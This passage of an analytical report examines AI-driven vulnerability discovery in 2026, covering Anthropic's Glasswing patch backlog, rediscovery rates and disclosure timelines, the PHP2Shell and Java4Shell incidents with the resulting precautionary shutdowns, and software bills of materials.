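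Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of reports without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day during that period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November queue, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The true queue is probably shorter, because Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the reports are wrong. Many reports also reach maintainers without any human check, because some projects ask for them that way. In May, 1,129 of Anthropic's reports were unchecked, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number at almost 5,000 by the autumn.

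Anthropic said in its May report that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with a queue of several years, unless the average covers only flaws that already had a patch. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average over those 75 would leave out all the slow cases.

### The dispute over the ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of individual flaws. Before telling a maintainer about a flaw, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the report. When it later publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real. The ledger partly answers Schneier (2026), who complained in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws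 had been patched and that the company asked people to trust it without details.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the programme is failing, since the ledger lists only 217 of 37,966 findings as "fixed". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported this count to a wider audience. Cornelißen checked it against the dashboard and found that the number is correct but the comparison is misleading. The dashboard counts 629 flaws as patched, including those whose maintainers never replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck's 37,966 also includes every suspected flaw the model flagged, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The trend also depends heavily on which count is used, since VulnCheck reports 15 new fixes in two months and the dashboard shows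 about 200.

VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's accuracy figure, which rose from 91.4% to 94.2% between August and November. Over that period, reviewers checked 1,368 more possible flaws, but the number confirmed rose by 1,433. The confirmed total could rise by more than the number checked only if Anthropic revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts them. The figure also counts a flaw as valid if the maintainers decline to fix it.

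Maintainers' experience with AI security reports varies. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, that AI reports had been appalling 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as people's and sometimes better. The curl project, which maintains a common tool for transferring data, had worse results. VulnCheck counts 34 published reports from the scanning service, of which curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

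In a separate test of the same service, professional testers reviewed 97 serious findings in 48 projects and judged only one invalid. The two results may be compatible, because testers check whether the code misbehaves as described, while maintainers also check whether an outsider could trigger the misbehavior. Anthropic admits that its reports can misunderstand a project's security assumptions. The maintainers' check is the relevant one for estimating correlated failure, because a mistake that no attacker can reach does not add to s, the yearly chance of a usable flaw.

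Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Companies using a commercial Anthropic tool on their own programs patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in Glasswing's first seven months. In a small project, Cornelißen reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with a reproducible demonstration, and says that 80% now have a fix. Cornelißen sent eight reports per project and Glasswing sent about seven and a half, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. Cornelißen attributes the difference to the checking of reports. The projects may also have been easier to deal with, and 15 projects are too few to establish the cause.

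This is a problem for shared components because a bank can assign its own staff to work on its own code, but our unpacking library has only two volunteers, however many banks rely on it. In June, VulnCheck was hearing that the teams who handle security reports at software companies were overwhelmed too.

### After the fix

Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until the maintainers write a patch. Vendors still have to add the patch to their products, and users have to install it. Judging by Log4Shell, this takes longest where a component sits deep inside other products. Finding flaws with AI does not by itself shorten this stage, and it adds work because every vendor has more new versions to test. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

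Lightwell is meant to reduce this delay. Its engineers backport fixes, rewriting each one to work with the older version a customer still runs. If a fix exists only in the newest version of a library, a bank may have to upgrade and test several other packages to use it. With a backported fix, the bank has much less to change. Customers can also ask Lightwell to prioritize a component they depend on.

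Organisations outside the programme wait for the ordinary public release. Red Hat says it passes applicable fixes back to the open-source projects, but it also protects its customers' period of secrecy. A large bank might therefore have a repaired Java library while a small hospital doesn't yet know that the library has a flaw. Giving some organisations fixes early reduces the number that can fail together, as the programme intends, but those still exposed will tend to have less money. It also gives more people a copy of the fix, and with it a clue to the flaw, before the public release.

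### More flaws and more attacks

If the exploited share stayed near 1.4% while the number of published flaws doubled, as VulnCheck's count indicates, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws published in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 700 of those from 2025.

The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that the number of exploited flaws has doubled is weak. In August, Garrity discussed VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), which summarised them as showing far more published flaws but no year-on-year growth in exploited ones. If so, the exploited share must have fallen in those months. Either exploitation caught up later in the year, or the two statements count different things. For example, a count of flaws first exploited in 2026 would include older flaws, while a share of the flaws published in 2026 would not.

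Much of the sudden increase in published flaws came from large vendors. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Mythos. Glasswing directly contributed few of the published flaws. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 to Anthropic, or 0.5% of the year's total, though this excludes any flaws the partners found and fixed in their own products.

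Attackers had exploited two of those 442 flaws, compared with about six expected at the usual rate of 1.4%. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty, and most of these flaws had been public for only a few months, so it is too early to conclude that AI finds flaws that attackers don't want. The 442 are also only the published flaws, usually published with a fix, and an attacker with a similar model would be more interested in the thousands still in the queue.

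### When two parties find the same flaw

Whether that queue is dangerous depends largely on how common rediscovery is.

Before AI could find software flaws, researchers produced two well-known and very different estimates of how often separate people find the same one. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of about 200 secret flaws and the programs that exploited them, and estimated that outsiders discovered and published 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 published flaws, mainly in browsers and phone software, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The samples probably explain part of the gap, because people who collect flaws for secret use prefer obscure ones, while many researchers examine the same browser code. The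 higher estimate is probably the better guide to popular shared components.

Suppose that others find a flaw at a steady rate, with a chance p over one year. The chance that somebody has found it after t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^t

The table applies this to flaws that stay secret for 30 or 90 days. The first two rows use the older estimates, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
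|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 17.2% | 43.3% |

A 5.4% chance that someone else finds the same flaw within 90 days is tolerable for one flaw, but if 4,000 flaws are kept secret at once, others would find more than 200 of them. Finding flaws in large numbers therefore makes secrecy less safe, even if the rediscovery rate for each flaw has not changed since 2017.

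Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no figure for the rate. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will publish the serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. By the formula, keeping a flaw secret for 30 days at a yearly rediscovery rate of 50% carries about the same risk as keeping it secret for 90 days at 20%, so the new 30-day limit would be proportionate if rediscovery had become roughly three times as fast.

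There is little hard evidence from 2026. The ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate, in the glossary to its dashboard, as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. The duplicates are therefore repeat findings by one company's models, although VulnCheck takes them as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger's entries, which suggests some convergence, but a model may also have described one mistake several times from different places in the code.

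Better evidence comes from Garrity's earlier review, which found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, compared with 202 fixed flaws listed in the ledger at the time. Programmers may have removed some of the 18 by accident while changing the code for other reasons. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings, and 11 were real but matched a known problem or another finding. If all 11 were already known to others, that would be 11%, but the published result doesn't separate the two groups.

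There is also one well-documented case of two groups finding the same flaw in the same period, as happened with Heartbleed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the security firm Wiz independently found and reported both flaws the project was repairing. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and people tend to write about coincidences rather than flaws that only one team found.

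All of these cases involve people who reported what they found. Attackers don't, so the observed rate omits their discoveries and is too low. The danger is also likely to be greatest in shared components, because defenders choose projects by how many others depend on them, attackers have the same reason to do so, and both may be using similar models. A flaw in a rarely used program might go unnoticed for years because fewer people are looking for it.

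### Whether a shorter secret helps

Secrecy still gives maintainers time to fix a flaw, but probably weeks or months rather than the years it once did. Cutting the disclosure period to 30 days makes sense if maintainers can keep up. If they can't, the flaw becomes public before it has a fix, and every attacker learns of it at once. Maintainers may well fall behind. Anthropic already has serious reports that are past its old 90-day limit, and in November it began giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes the reports.

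Publishing a flaw has some use even without a patch. Once the flaw is public, our hospital's IT manager could switch off the upload page, but only if they knew that the bed program contains the unpacking library, and they probably don't. A public warning about a component helps organisations that know they use it, so it works better for web servers than for code five levels down in a program's dependencies.

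Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and agrees a schedule with the vendor instead. Flaws that attackers are already using have a seven-day limit. The company is also shortening the time between a patch and the publication of full technical details from 45 days to 30. If half of the organisations that still lack a fix install it in each 30-day period, as in the earlier example, 50% would lack it after 30 days and about 35% after 45. The extra 15 days would protect fewer organisations than this difference suggests, however, because attackers can study the patch itself as soon as it is public.

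curl has gone further. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of the number it receives. For minor flaws this seems reasonable, since handling a report in secret costs volunteers time that they could spend on the repair.

### The defenders' head start

Defenders have so far had the strongest models first. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview in April because it expected other companies to match the model soon. One measure of this advantage is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching, lag behind the strongest models. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

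A head start of six to seven months from Glasswing's launch on 7 April ends in October or early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws reported to them, so the head start was long enough to find the flaws but much too short to fix most of them.

The estimate overstates defenders' head start on easy flaws. It describes when open models catch up with the best closed ones, but an attacker doesn't need the best model to find an easy flaw. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Defenders may therefore have had no head start on the easier flaws. However, a model that can find a flaw may still be poor at turning it into a reliable attack, which gives defenders somewhat longer.

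More money and reviewers would help only if they reach the people who write and install fixes. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports, and now tries to send a proposed patch with each report. In OpenAI's PHP repair, PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections before the public learned of the flaws. Even with this help, the work on two flaws in one component took about two months.

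## Two AI-found flaws of autumn 2026: PHP2Shell and Java4Shell

PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that took more than two months to repair, and Java4Shell, a Java flaw that Calif found, became public within four weeks of each other. Either could let an attacker take control of a server without a password, and organisations in almost every sector run PHP, Java or both. The two cases are therefore the closest yet to a direct test of whether an AI-found flaw can make many organisations fail together. After the PHP announcement, banks, airlines and ministries lost services at the same time, but in the known cases they had switched those services off themselves.

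### From an old suspicion to a leak

AI's discovery of the PHP problem built on earlier human work. In 2024, while repairing a fault found by an outside audit, one of PHP's developers noticed signs of a deeper mistake in how PHP manages memory. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of the language's developers, explains why nobody fixed it in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developers knew of no way for an attacker to use the mistake, and every repair they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a structural failure.

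AI helped supply the missing proof. Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day, and Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), Wiz used the same model as Calif, GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who reported the attack, used PHP's history of similar bugs to choose where to look. He warns that generic prompts will not uncover every flaw.

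The three searches had a lot in common, so three reports in two weeks are weaker evidence of rediscovery than they appear. Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme, and at least two of the three teams used the same OpenAI model. The PHP Foundation had scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the problem was. Evidently, a later search can still add something after a strong model has scanned the code.

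The repair took 71 days from the first report. The flaws were in code that nearly every request to a PHP site passes through, so a careless fix could have broken much of the web. Since July, the same small team had worked through more than 100 security reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A strict 30-day limit on secrecy would have made the flaws public on 10 September, almost six weeks before anyone could install a fix.

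PHP planned to release the fix on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the two flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online, and the project moved the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept spreading after its removal. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, released software containing it more than six hours early. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) quotes the Foundation's complaint that attackers could study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions.

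These leaks cannot explain the first known attack. One of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers got out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. By then developers, several research firms and the companies preparing fixes all knew about the flaws, so someone may have leaked the information or had it stolen. The attacker may instead have found the flaws independently. The attempt alone doesn't show which happened, but a leak seems at least as likely, because a repair on this scale involves so many people.

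The fixed versions came out at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the end of the day. People reacted quickly, but these counts are a poor measure of how many were attacking, because one program can send thousands of requests and some senders may have been researchers.

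### Services switched off as a precaution

The Dutch government took DigiD, the login for its online services, offline at least two hours before PHP released the fix, according to Gore-Langton's *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (2026). Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Finland's state IT provider, Valtori, also shut down government web services. Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) adds a British city council, and Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) mentions websites with users all over the world.

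Most of the shutdowns journalists listed were in Japan. AsiaOne's *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet* (2026) and Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026) name many of the companies and ministries involved. 钱's Chinese-language report *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务* (2026) describes what passengers could no longer do online. News On Japan's *PHP Security Flaw Forces Shutdowns Across Japan, Including Takaichi's Website* is the best guide to which services came back.

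| Place and sector | Services suspended | Timing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, finance | Some online services at Nomura, Daiwa Securities, MUFG Bank, Mizuho Bank, Resona Bank and regional banks | Mizuho and Resona had restored branch bookings by 23 October | AsiaOne, Xinhua, News On Japan |
| Japan, airlines | Some services at ANA; refunds and flight changes at Skymark | Suspended by 22–23 October | AsiaOne, 钱 |
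| Japan, railways | Some services at JR East; about 60 JR West group websites; train information and some bookings at JR Shikoku | JR East had restored some services by 23 October | AsiaOne, 钱 |
| Japan, government | Parts of the finance and health ministries' websites; some services at the tax and weather agencies; a police website | Some weather and volcano data still missing at 15:00 on 22 October | AsiaOne, Xinhua, News On Japan |
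| Japan, food | Apps for the Sukiya and Hama-sushi chains; online orders at CoCo Ichibanya | From the night of 21 October for Sukiya and Hama-sushi | Xinhua, News On Japan |
| Japan, telecoms | SoftBank's emergency alerts to mobile phones | Suspended on 23 October | AsiaOne |
| Netherlands, government and media | DigiD, the parliament's website, the cyber and data protection agencies' websites, some systems at the news agency ANP | Offline before the fix on 21 October | Gore-Langton |
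| Finland, government | Government web services | Shut down on 21 October and patched overnight | Evertiq |
| France, telecoms | Some websites and applications at Orange | Temporary | Evertiq |
| Britain, local government | Oxford City Council's website | Offline on 21 October | Xinhua |
| Worldwide websites | Some Wikipedia services; 4chan | Until patched | Sabin |

In most of these cases, people lost a website or a booking page while the organisation kept working. Japan's bankers' association, for example, had found no effect on payments between banks. SoftBank is the most worrying exception, because its customers would not have received earthquake or tsunami warnings during the maintenance. The fix had been available for about two days by then, so SoftBank was stopping the service to repair it.

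The shutdowns were a common-cause failure, but the cause was an announcement rather than an attack. The model of 100 organisations omits this possibility, because in it an organisation fails only when an attack on it succeeds. Suppose a flaw becomes public and an attack would work at only 2 of the 100, but 20 switch off their services while they investigate. The disruption then affects ten times as many organisations as attackers could have disrupted, although it is probably milder and shorter.

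An organisation can even shut down its website over a flaw it doesn't have. Takayuki Sugiura of the Japan Hackers Association told News On Japan that owners may not know their systems run PHP, and that even experienced specialists may struggle to tell, particularly when a contractor runs the system. If managers can't find out within an hour, closing the website is the safe choice. Official advice also pushed them towards closing. Japan's chief cabinet secretary urged website operators to install the fix or take affected pages offline until they could, South Korea raised its alert level, and China's industry ministry told organisations to upgrade. Such advice reaches every sector on the same day, so it also makes organisations' decisions more alike.

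It's hard to say how correlated the shutdowns were. Greig put the number of websites taken offline on 21 October in the hundreds, while an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Even 1,000 closed websites would be a tiny fraction of that. But the closures were concentrated in government, finance and transport, especially in Japan, though reporters were also more likely to notice well-known names. Nobody seems to have counted the Japanese banks that used PHP and stayed online, a count needed to estimate the correlation among banks.

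Before the fix came out, switching off a vulnerable website was the surest protection, and at least one attacker already seemed to know about the flaws. A shutdown also lets the owner choose what to stop and when to restart it, which a victim of ransomware cannot do. For a tax office holding millions of people's records, a night offline seems a reasonable precaution. The case for suspending an alert system is weaker, because a missed tsunami warning could do more harm than a break-in.

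### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

Officials found no successful attacks in the first day or two. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had seen only failed attempts, and its vice-president called the flaws "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit" (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The head of the Dutch agency had seen no sign of active misuse, and Japan's government had received no reports of damage. The company behind Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes and knew of no break-ins among the more than 5 million sites it protects.

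These statements are useful but came very early, and officials usually learn of a break-in only when a victim notices and reports it. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 requests attempting to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. About a tenth of the requests came in a single hour that morning, so interest was still growing five days after the fix. At least 171 of the addresses had gone beyond probing and sent code for the target to run.

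Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, the best evidence that attackers could succeed. In each one, Karimi could trace the attacker's request to a shell, a program through which an intruder gives a computer commands. Karimi had deliberately set up the decoys to make the attack easier, so the break-ins show that real attackers had a working method but not how often it would succeed against an ordinary website.

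Private researchers had got further. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, described an attack his firm had developed but not released as "production-grade", meaning that it worked against several common setups with their normal protections switched on. If so, a skilled team could overcome the obstacles that were stopping most attackers.

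On 23 October Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. It withdrew the statement on 25 October because it could not confirm that the intruders had got in through either flaw. The attack may well have happened, but it is no longer evidence about PHP.

### Coincidence in a busy week

Unit 42's mistake is easy to make because other attacks continue while attention is on one flaw. During the same period, intruders broke into a foreign-exchange trading service run by GMO Internet Group, a Japanese financial and internet company. GMO received a demand for money, its shares fell by almost 16%, and its chief executive wrote that the internet was "starting to break down". Anyone listing Japanese companies in trouble that week could easily have grouped GMO with Nomura and MUFG.

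According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese companies compensate users as cyberattacks buffet economy* (2026), however, GMO did not mention any connection to PHP. Its chief executive instead blamed the company's slow response to problems that its own security testers had found. The security company TrendAI counted 723 incidents in Japan in the year to 20 October, or at least two a day on average. At that rate, Japan could have expected roughly 15 incidents that week even without PHP2Shell.

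Outages can also coincide by chance. Suppose 1,000 well-known organisations each have one noticeable outage a year, on unrelated days. There would be an average of 2.7 outages a day, and on about three days in ten at least four organisations would have one. Chance alone could easily produce a day when a software company, a bank, an airline and an air traffic agency all had trouble, even though it would look as if the outages had a common cause.

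To distinguish correlated failures from chance, researchers need to know how many failures occur on a normal day. Parametrix provided this baseline for the CrowdStrike outage by counting interruptions on ordinary days. Researchers also need evidence of a shared cause in each case. For most of the PHP shutdowns this evidence is clear, because the organisations or their governments said why the services were down.

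### Java4Shell

Calif found Java4Shell in OpenJDK, the free version of the Java runtime, while auditing it with OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool. Researchers at another firm, Oligo Security, noted that the first working attack had taken only a few hours to develop. The disclosure went more smoothly than PHP's. Oracle, the company that leads Java's development, released the fix on 17 November, the day Calif published its findings, and CISA told organisations to install it that evening. Calif withheld details of its attacks on particular products to give users time to upgrade. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, found no reports that anyone had exploited the flaw by then.

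The flaw was in code that speeds up a common data-conversion task on certain processors. Calif points out that this code shipped with every copy of Java, although few programs need the extra speed. Heartbleed and Log4Shell also came from features that most users did not need. When a component serves thousands of different customers, its developers tend to add features for each of them, and mistakes in those features can expose everyone else.

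Java4Shell also shows how products from different makers can inherit the same mistake. Calif reported that it could run its own code on servers through each of the products in the table. It demonstrated a complete break-in for Keycloak.

| Product | Maker | What it does | Does the attacker need an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keycloak | Open-source project | Handles logins | No |
| PingFederate | Ping Identity | Handles logins across organisations | No |
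| Jira | Atlassian | Tracks tasks | No |
| Confluence | Atlassian | Stores shared documents | No |
| Jenkins | Open-source project | Builds and tests software | No |
| Kafka | Apache | Passes data between programs | Yes |
| Solr | Apache | Searches data | Yes |
| Elasticsearch | Elastic | Searches data | Yes |

Intruder's *CVE-2026-114938* (2026) adds Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. A buyer comparing these products would have had no obvious reason to think they could fail together. A hospital that used PingFederate and a bank that used Keycloak had different login systems, but both relied on Java.

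Some of these products could also turn a common-cause failure into contagion. An intruder who controls a company's login system may be able to enter its other systems, and one who controls Jenkins might plant code in the software the company builds for its customers.

Servers with ARM processors did not have the flaw, so differences in hardware protected some organisations. The researcher samczsun showed that an attacker could compromise some Java programs when they connected to a malicious server, so internet-facing servers were not the only possible targets.

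Calif scored the flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity, while Oracle gave it 8.1 and called it "difficult to exploit". Two versions of the scoring scale are in use, which may explain part of the gap. Neither company is a neutral judge, since Calif benefits from attention to its discovery and Oracle benefits if its customers stay calm. Their views are closer than their scores, though, because Calif also said that each product needs its own attack.

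That should limit the number of victims, as long as adapting the attack takes a lot of work. But Calif said that AI agents had produced most of its attacks on individual products nearly on their own. This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can reduce the protection that comes from varied systems, though it comes from a laboratory. Calif understood the flaw thoroughly and could try its attacks on copies of each product until one worked. A criminal attacking a hospital's server has less information and may crash it or set off an alarm.

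### Patching and exploitation up to December

After their release, both fixes still had to reach many systems. The PHP fix covered only version 8.2 and later, because the project no longer repairs older ones. In VirusTotal's analysis, at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million addresses running PHP (15%) had a version too old for official repairs. Only 85,000 (less than 2%) had been running the newest releases just before the fix. The analysis measured which versions people ran, not whether an attacker could exploit them, and some Linux distributors repair old versions themselves. Still, Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

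Someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw two days after the October fix. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers were still preparing the update for it on 19 November. For almost four weeks, even owners who kept PHP up to date had a publicly known flaw that no update fixed.

Java's fix came out in the same month as an Oracle update covering 652 flaws across the company's products, so some customers had a lot to test at once. They also had to find copies of Java built into other companies' products. On 2 December, *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (Paganini, 2026) still included advice for security teams on what to check, and described applications such as Jenkins and Confluence as at risk.

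The evidence on exploitation is older than the evidence on patching. By 26 October, five days after the fix for PHP2Shell was released, no confirmed break-in at a real organisation through that flaw was public. The same was true of Java4Shell on 17 November, the day its fix was released. Attackers were still developing their methods, so these early counts are a weak guide to the eventual number of victims, especially among organisations that never patch.

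### Why PHP2Shell did so little known damage

Fast patching probably protected many large organisations. Banks and ministries closed their services or installed the fix within a day or two, before most attackers had a working attack. But hundreds of thousands of other servers ran outdated versions, and their owners could hardly have patched them all in five days. If an easy and reliable attack had existed, criminals could have used it on those servers in large numbers. Patch speed therefore doesn't explain why there was no such wave of attacks.

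Firewalls may be part of the explanation. Companies such as Cloudflare had prepared protections before the announcement, and these could cover a website even if its owner had done nothing. Wordfence's record of no known break-ins comes from sites with a firewall, so it doesn't show what happened to sites without one.

Break-ins could also have gone unnoticed. A spy who copied a ministry's files would have tried to leave no trace, and a small business might not discover an intruder for months. Poor detection is a less convincing explanation for why no mass attacks were reported. Criminals who break into thousands of websites usually want to demand money, mine cryptocurrency or send visitors to malicious pages, and somebody tends to notice when this happens on such a scale. The security company Sophos was watching for a mass attack and had found none by 26 October.

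The best explanation for why attackers moved much more slowly in the first five days than the BSI had expected is that the flaws were hard to exploit. Researchers at Wiz said that proving the flaws exploitable had taken "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Karimi's decoys are particularly informative because they ran an unpatched version and recorded everything that happened on them, so patching could not have blocked an attack there, and a successful one could not have gone unnoticed. Attackers did succeed, but on servers whose setup made the task easier. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr also concluded that nobody was yet exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately.

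In the model's terms, a usable flaw had appeared but q, the share of organisations at which an attack works, was still low. Varied configurations did protect organisations, as Schneier had argued in 2010, even though attackers could now use AI to adapt their methods. How long that protection will last is much less certain. If Trail of Bits' attack works as Guido described, criminals who obtained it or built their own would raise q sharply. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs expected "a much bigger mess" if someone turned it against ordinary WordPress sites, many of whose owners have never heard of PHP2Shell.

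## Software bills of materials as a measuring instrument

During the PHP2Shell shutdowns, some website owners may not have known whether their systems ran PHP at all. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in one product, is supposed to settle such questions. With accurate SBOMs from enough vendors, researchers might also be able to work out how many hospitals and banks depend on our unpacking library before anyone finds a flaw in it.

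### What a list contains

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with 17 partner agencies, lists 17 pieces of information that an SBOM should include. Eight of them describe each component. The entry for the unpacking library in the hospital's bed program might look like this (the names and values are invented).

| Field | Value |
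|---|---|
| Component name | tinyunpack |
| Producer | The tinyunpack project |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/tinyunpack@2.3.1 |
| Dependency relationship | Needed by the image package, pagescan 4.0.2 |
| License | MIT |
| Hash value | 7d1e…c94a |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |

The identifier lets a computer look the component up in a database of known flaws. The hash is a fingerprint calculated from the file, so two organisations with the same hash have the same file. The other nine fields describe the list. They include who made it, when, with which tool, and whether they made it before, during or after the build, which turns source code into a working program.

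In the original version of this guidance, published in 2021, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked only for direct dependencies. The 2026 version also covers transitive ones, so the unpacking library should now appear even though it is three levels down. A vendor that leaves something out should state in the SBOM whether it is unknown or withheld.

Vendors write SBOMs in one of two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP. Either format can hold the entry above. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that SPDX was widely adopted and that CycloneDX supported security information better.

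An SBOM shows that a product contains a flawed component, but not whether the flaw can be exploited in that product. A vendor can provide this information in a companion file called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which marks the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For example, a VEX file could mark MongoDB as not affected by network attacks on its flawed copy of Brotli, sparing users an unnecessary repair.

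VEX provides some evidence of exposure as well as vulnerability, but it can't show which hospitals are exposed, because the vendor of the bed program doesn't know which of them have switched off the upload page. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer "not affected". They need to judge every combination of flaw and product separately, and with 100,000 new flaws a year, few could keep up without automation.

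### Who has to produce one

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, brought SBOMs into US government purchasing. The memoranda that put the order into practice let each agency decide whether to ask for SBOMs, though Bhuiyan and colleagues call the order a mandate. The memoranda did require agencies to collect a form in which vendors attested that they followed secure development practices, as Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) explains.

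The White House budget office withdrew those memoranda on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, by the office's director (Vought, 2026), called the old rules "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and they may require vendors by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. Researchers probably lost little data from the change, since the attestation form didn't list components.

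The duty is firmer for medical devices. Since March 2023, US law has required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM when they apply to sell a new device that can connect to the internet. The trade magazine 24x7 calls SBOMs a key tool for people who manage hospital equipment, but the law requires manufacturers to give the list only to the FDA.

The broadest law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with digital elements sold in the EU. According to Tamanna and Uddin, the duty to report problems began on 11 September 2026, and the remaining provisions, including the SBOM requirement, apply from 11 December 2027.

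| Program | Who must produce an SBOM | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | Vendors whose contract requires it | The agency that asked | Each agency decides |
| CISA's minimum elements | Nobody | Any buyer who asks and gets one | Guidance, updated in July 2026 |
| US medical device law | Makers of new internet-capable devices | The FDA | In force since 2023 |
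| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most digital products sold in the EU | Authorities, on request | SBOM duty starts in December 2027 |

Our hospital would not automatically receive an SBOM for its bed program under any of these rules, even after 2027. European manufacturers have to keep the list in their technical documentation but don't have to publish it. The Act also only requires the list to cover direct dependencies, so a vendor could comply by listing the document package and omitting the unpacking library. A bank that writes its own cheque scanner and doesn't sell it needs no list.

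### How accurate the lists are

Vendors normally produce SBOMs with a generator, a program that scans a project and lists the components it finds. CISA writes that these tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but studies from the same summer give much less reason for confidence.

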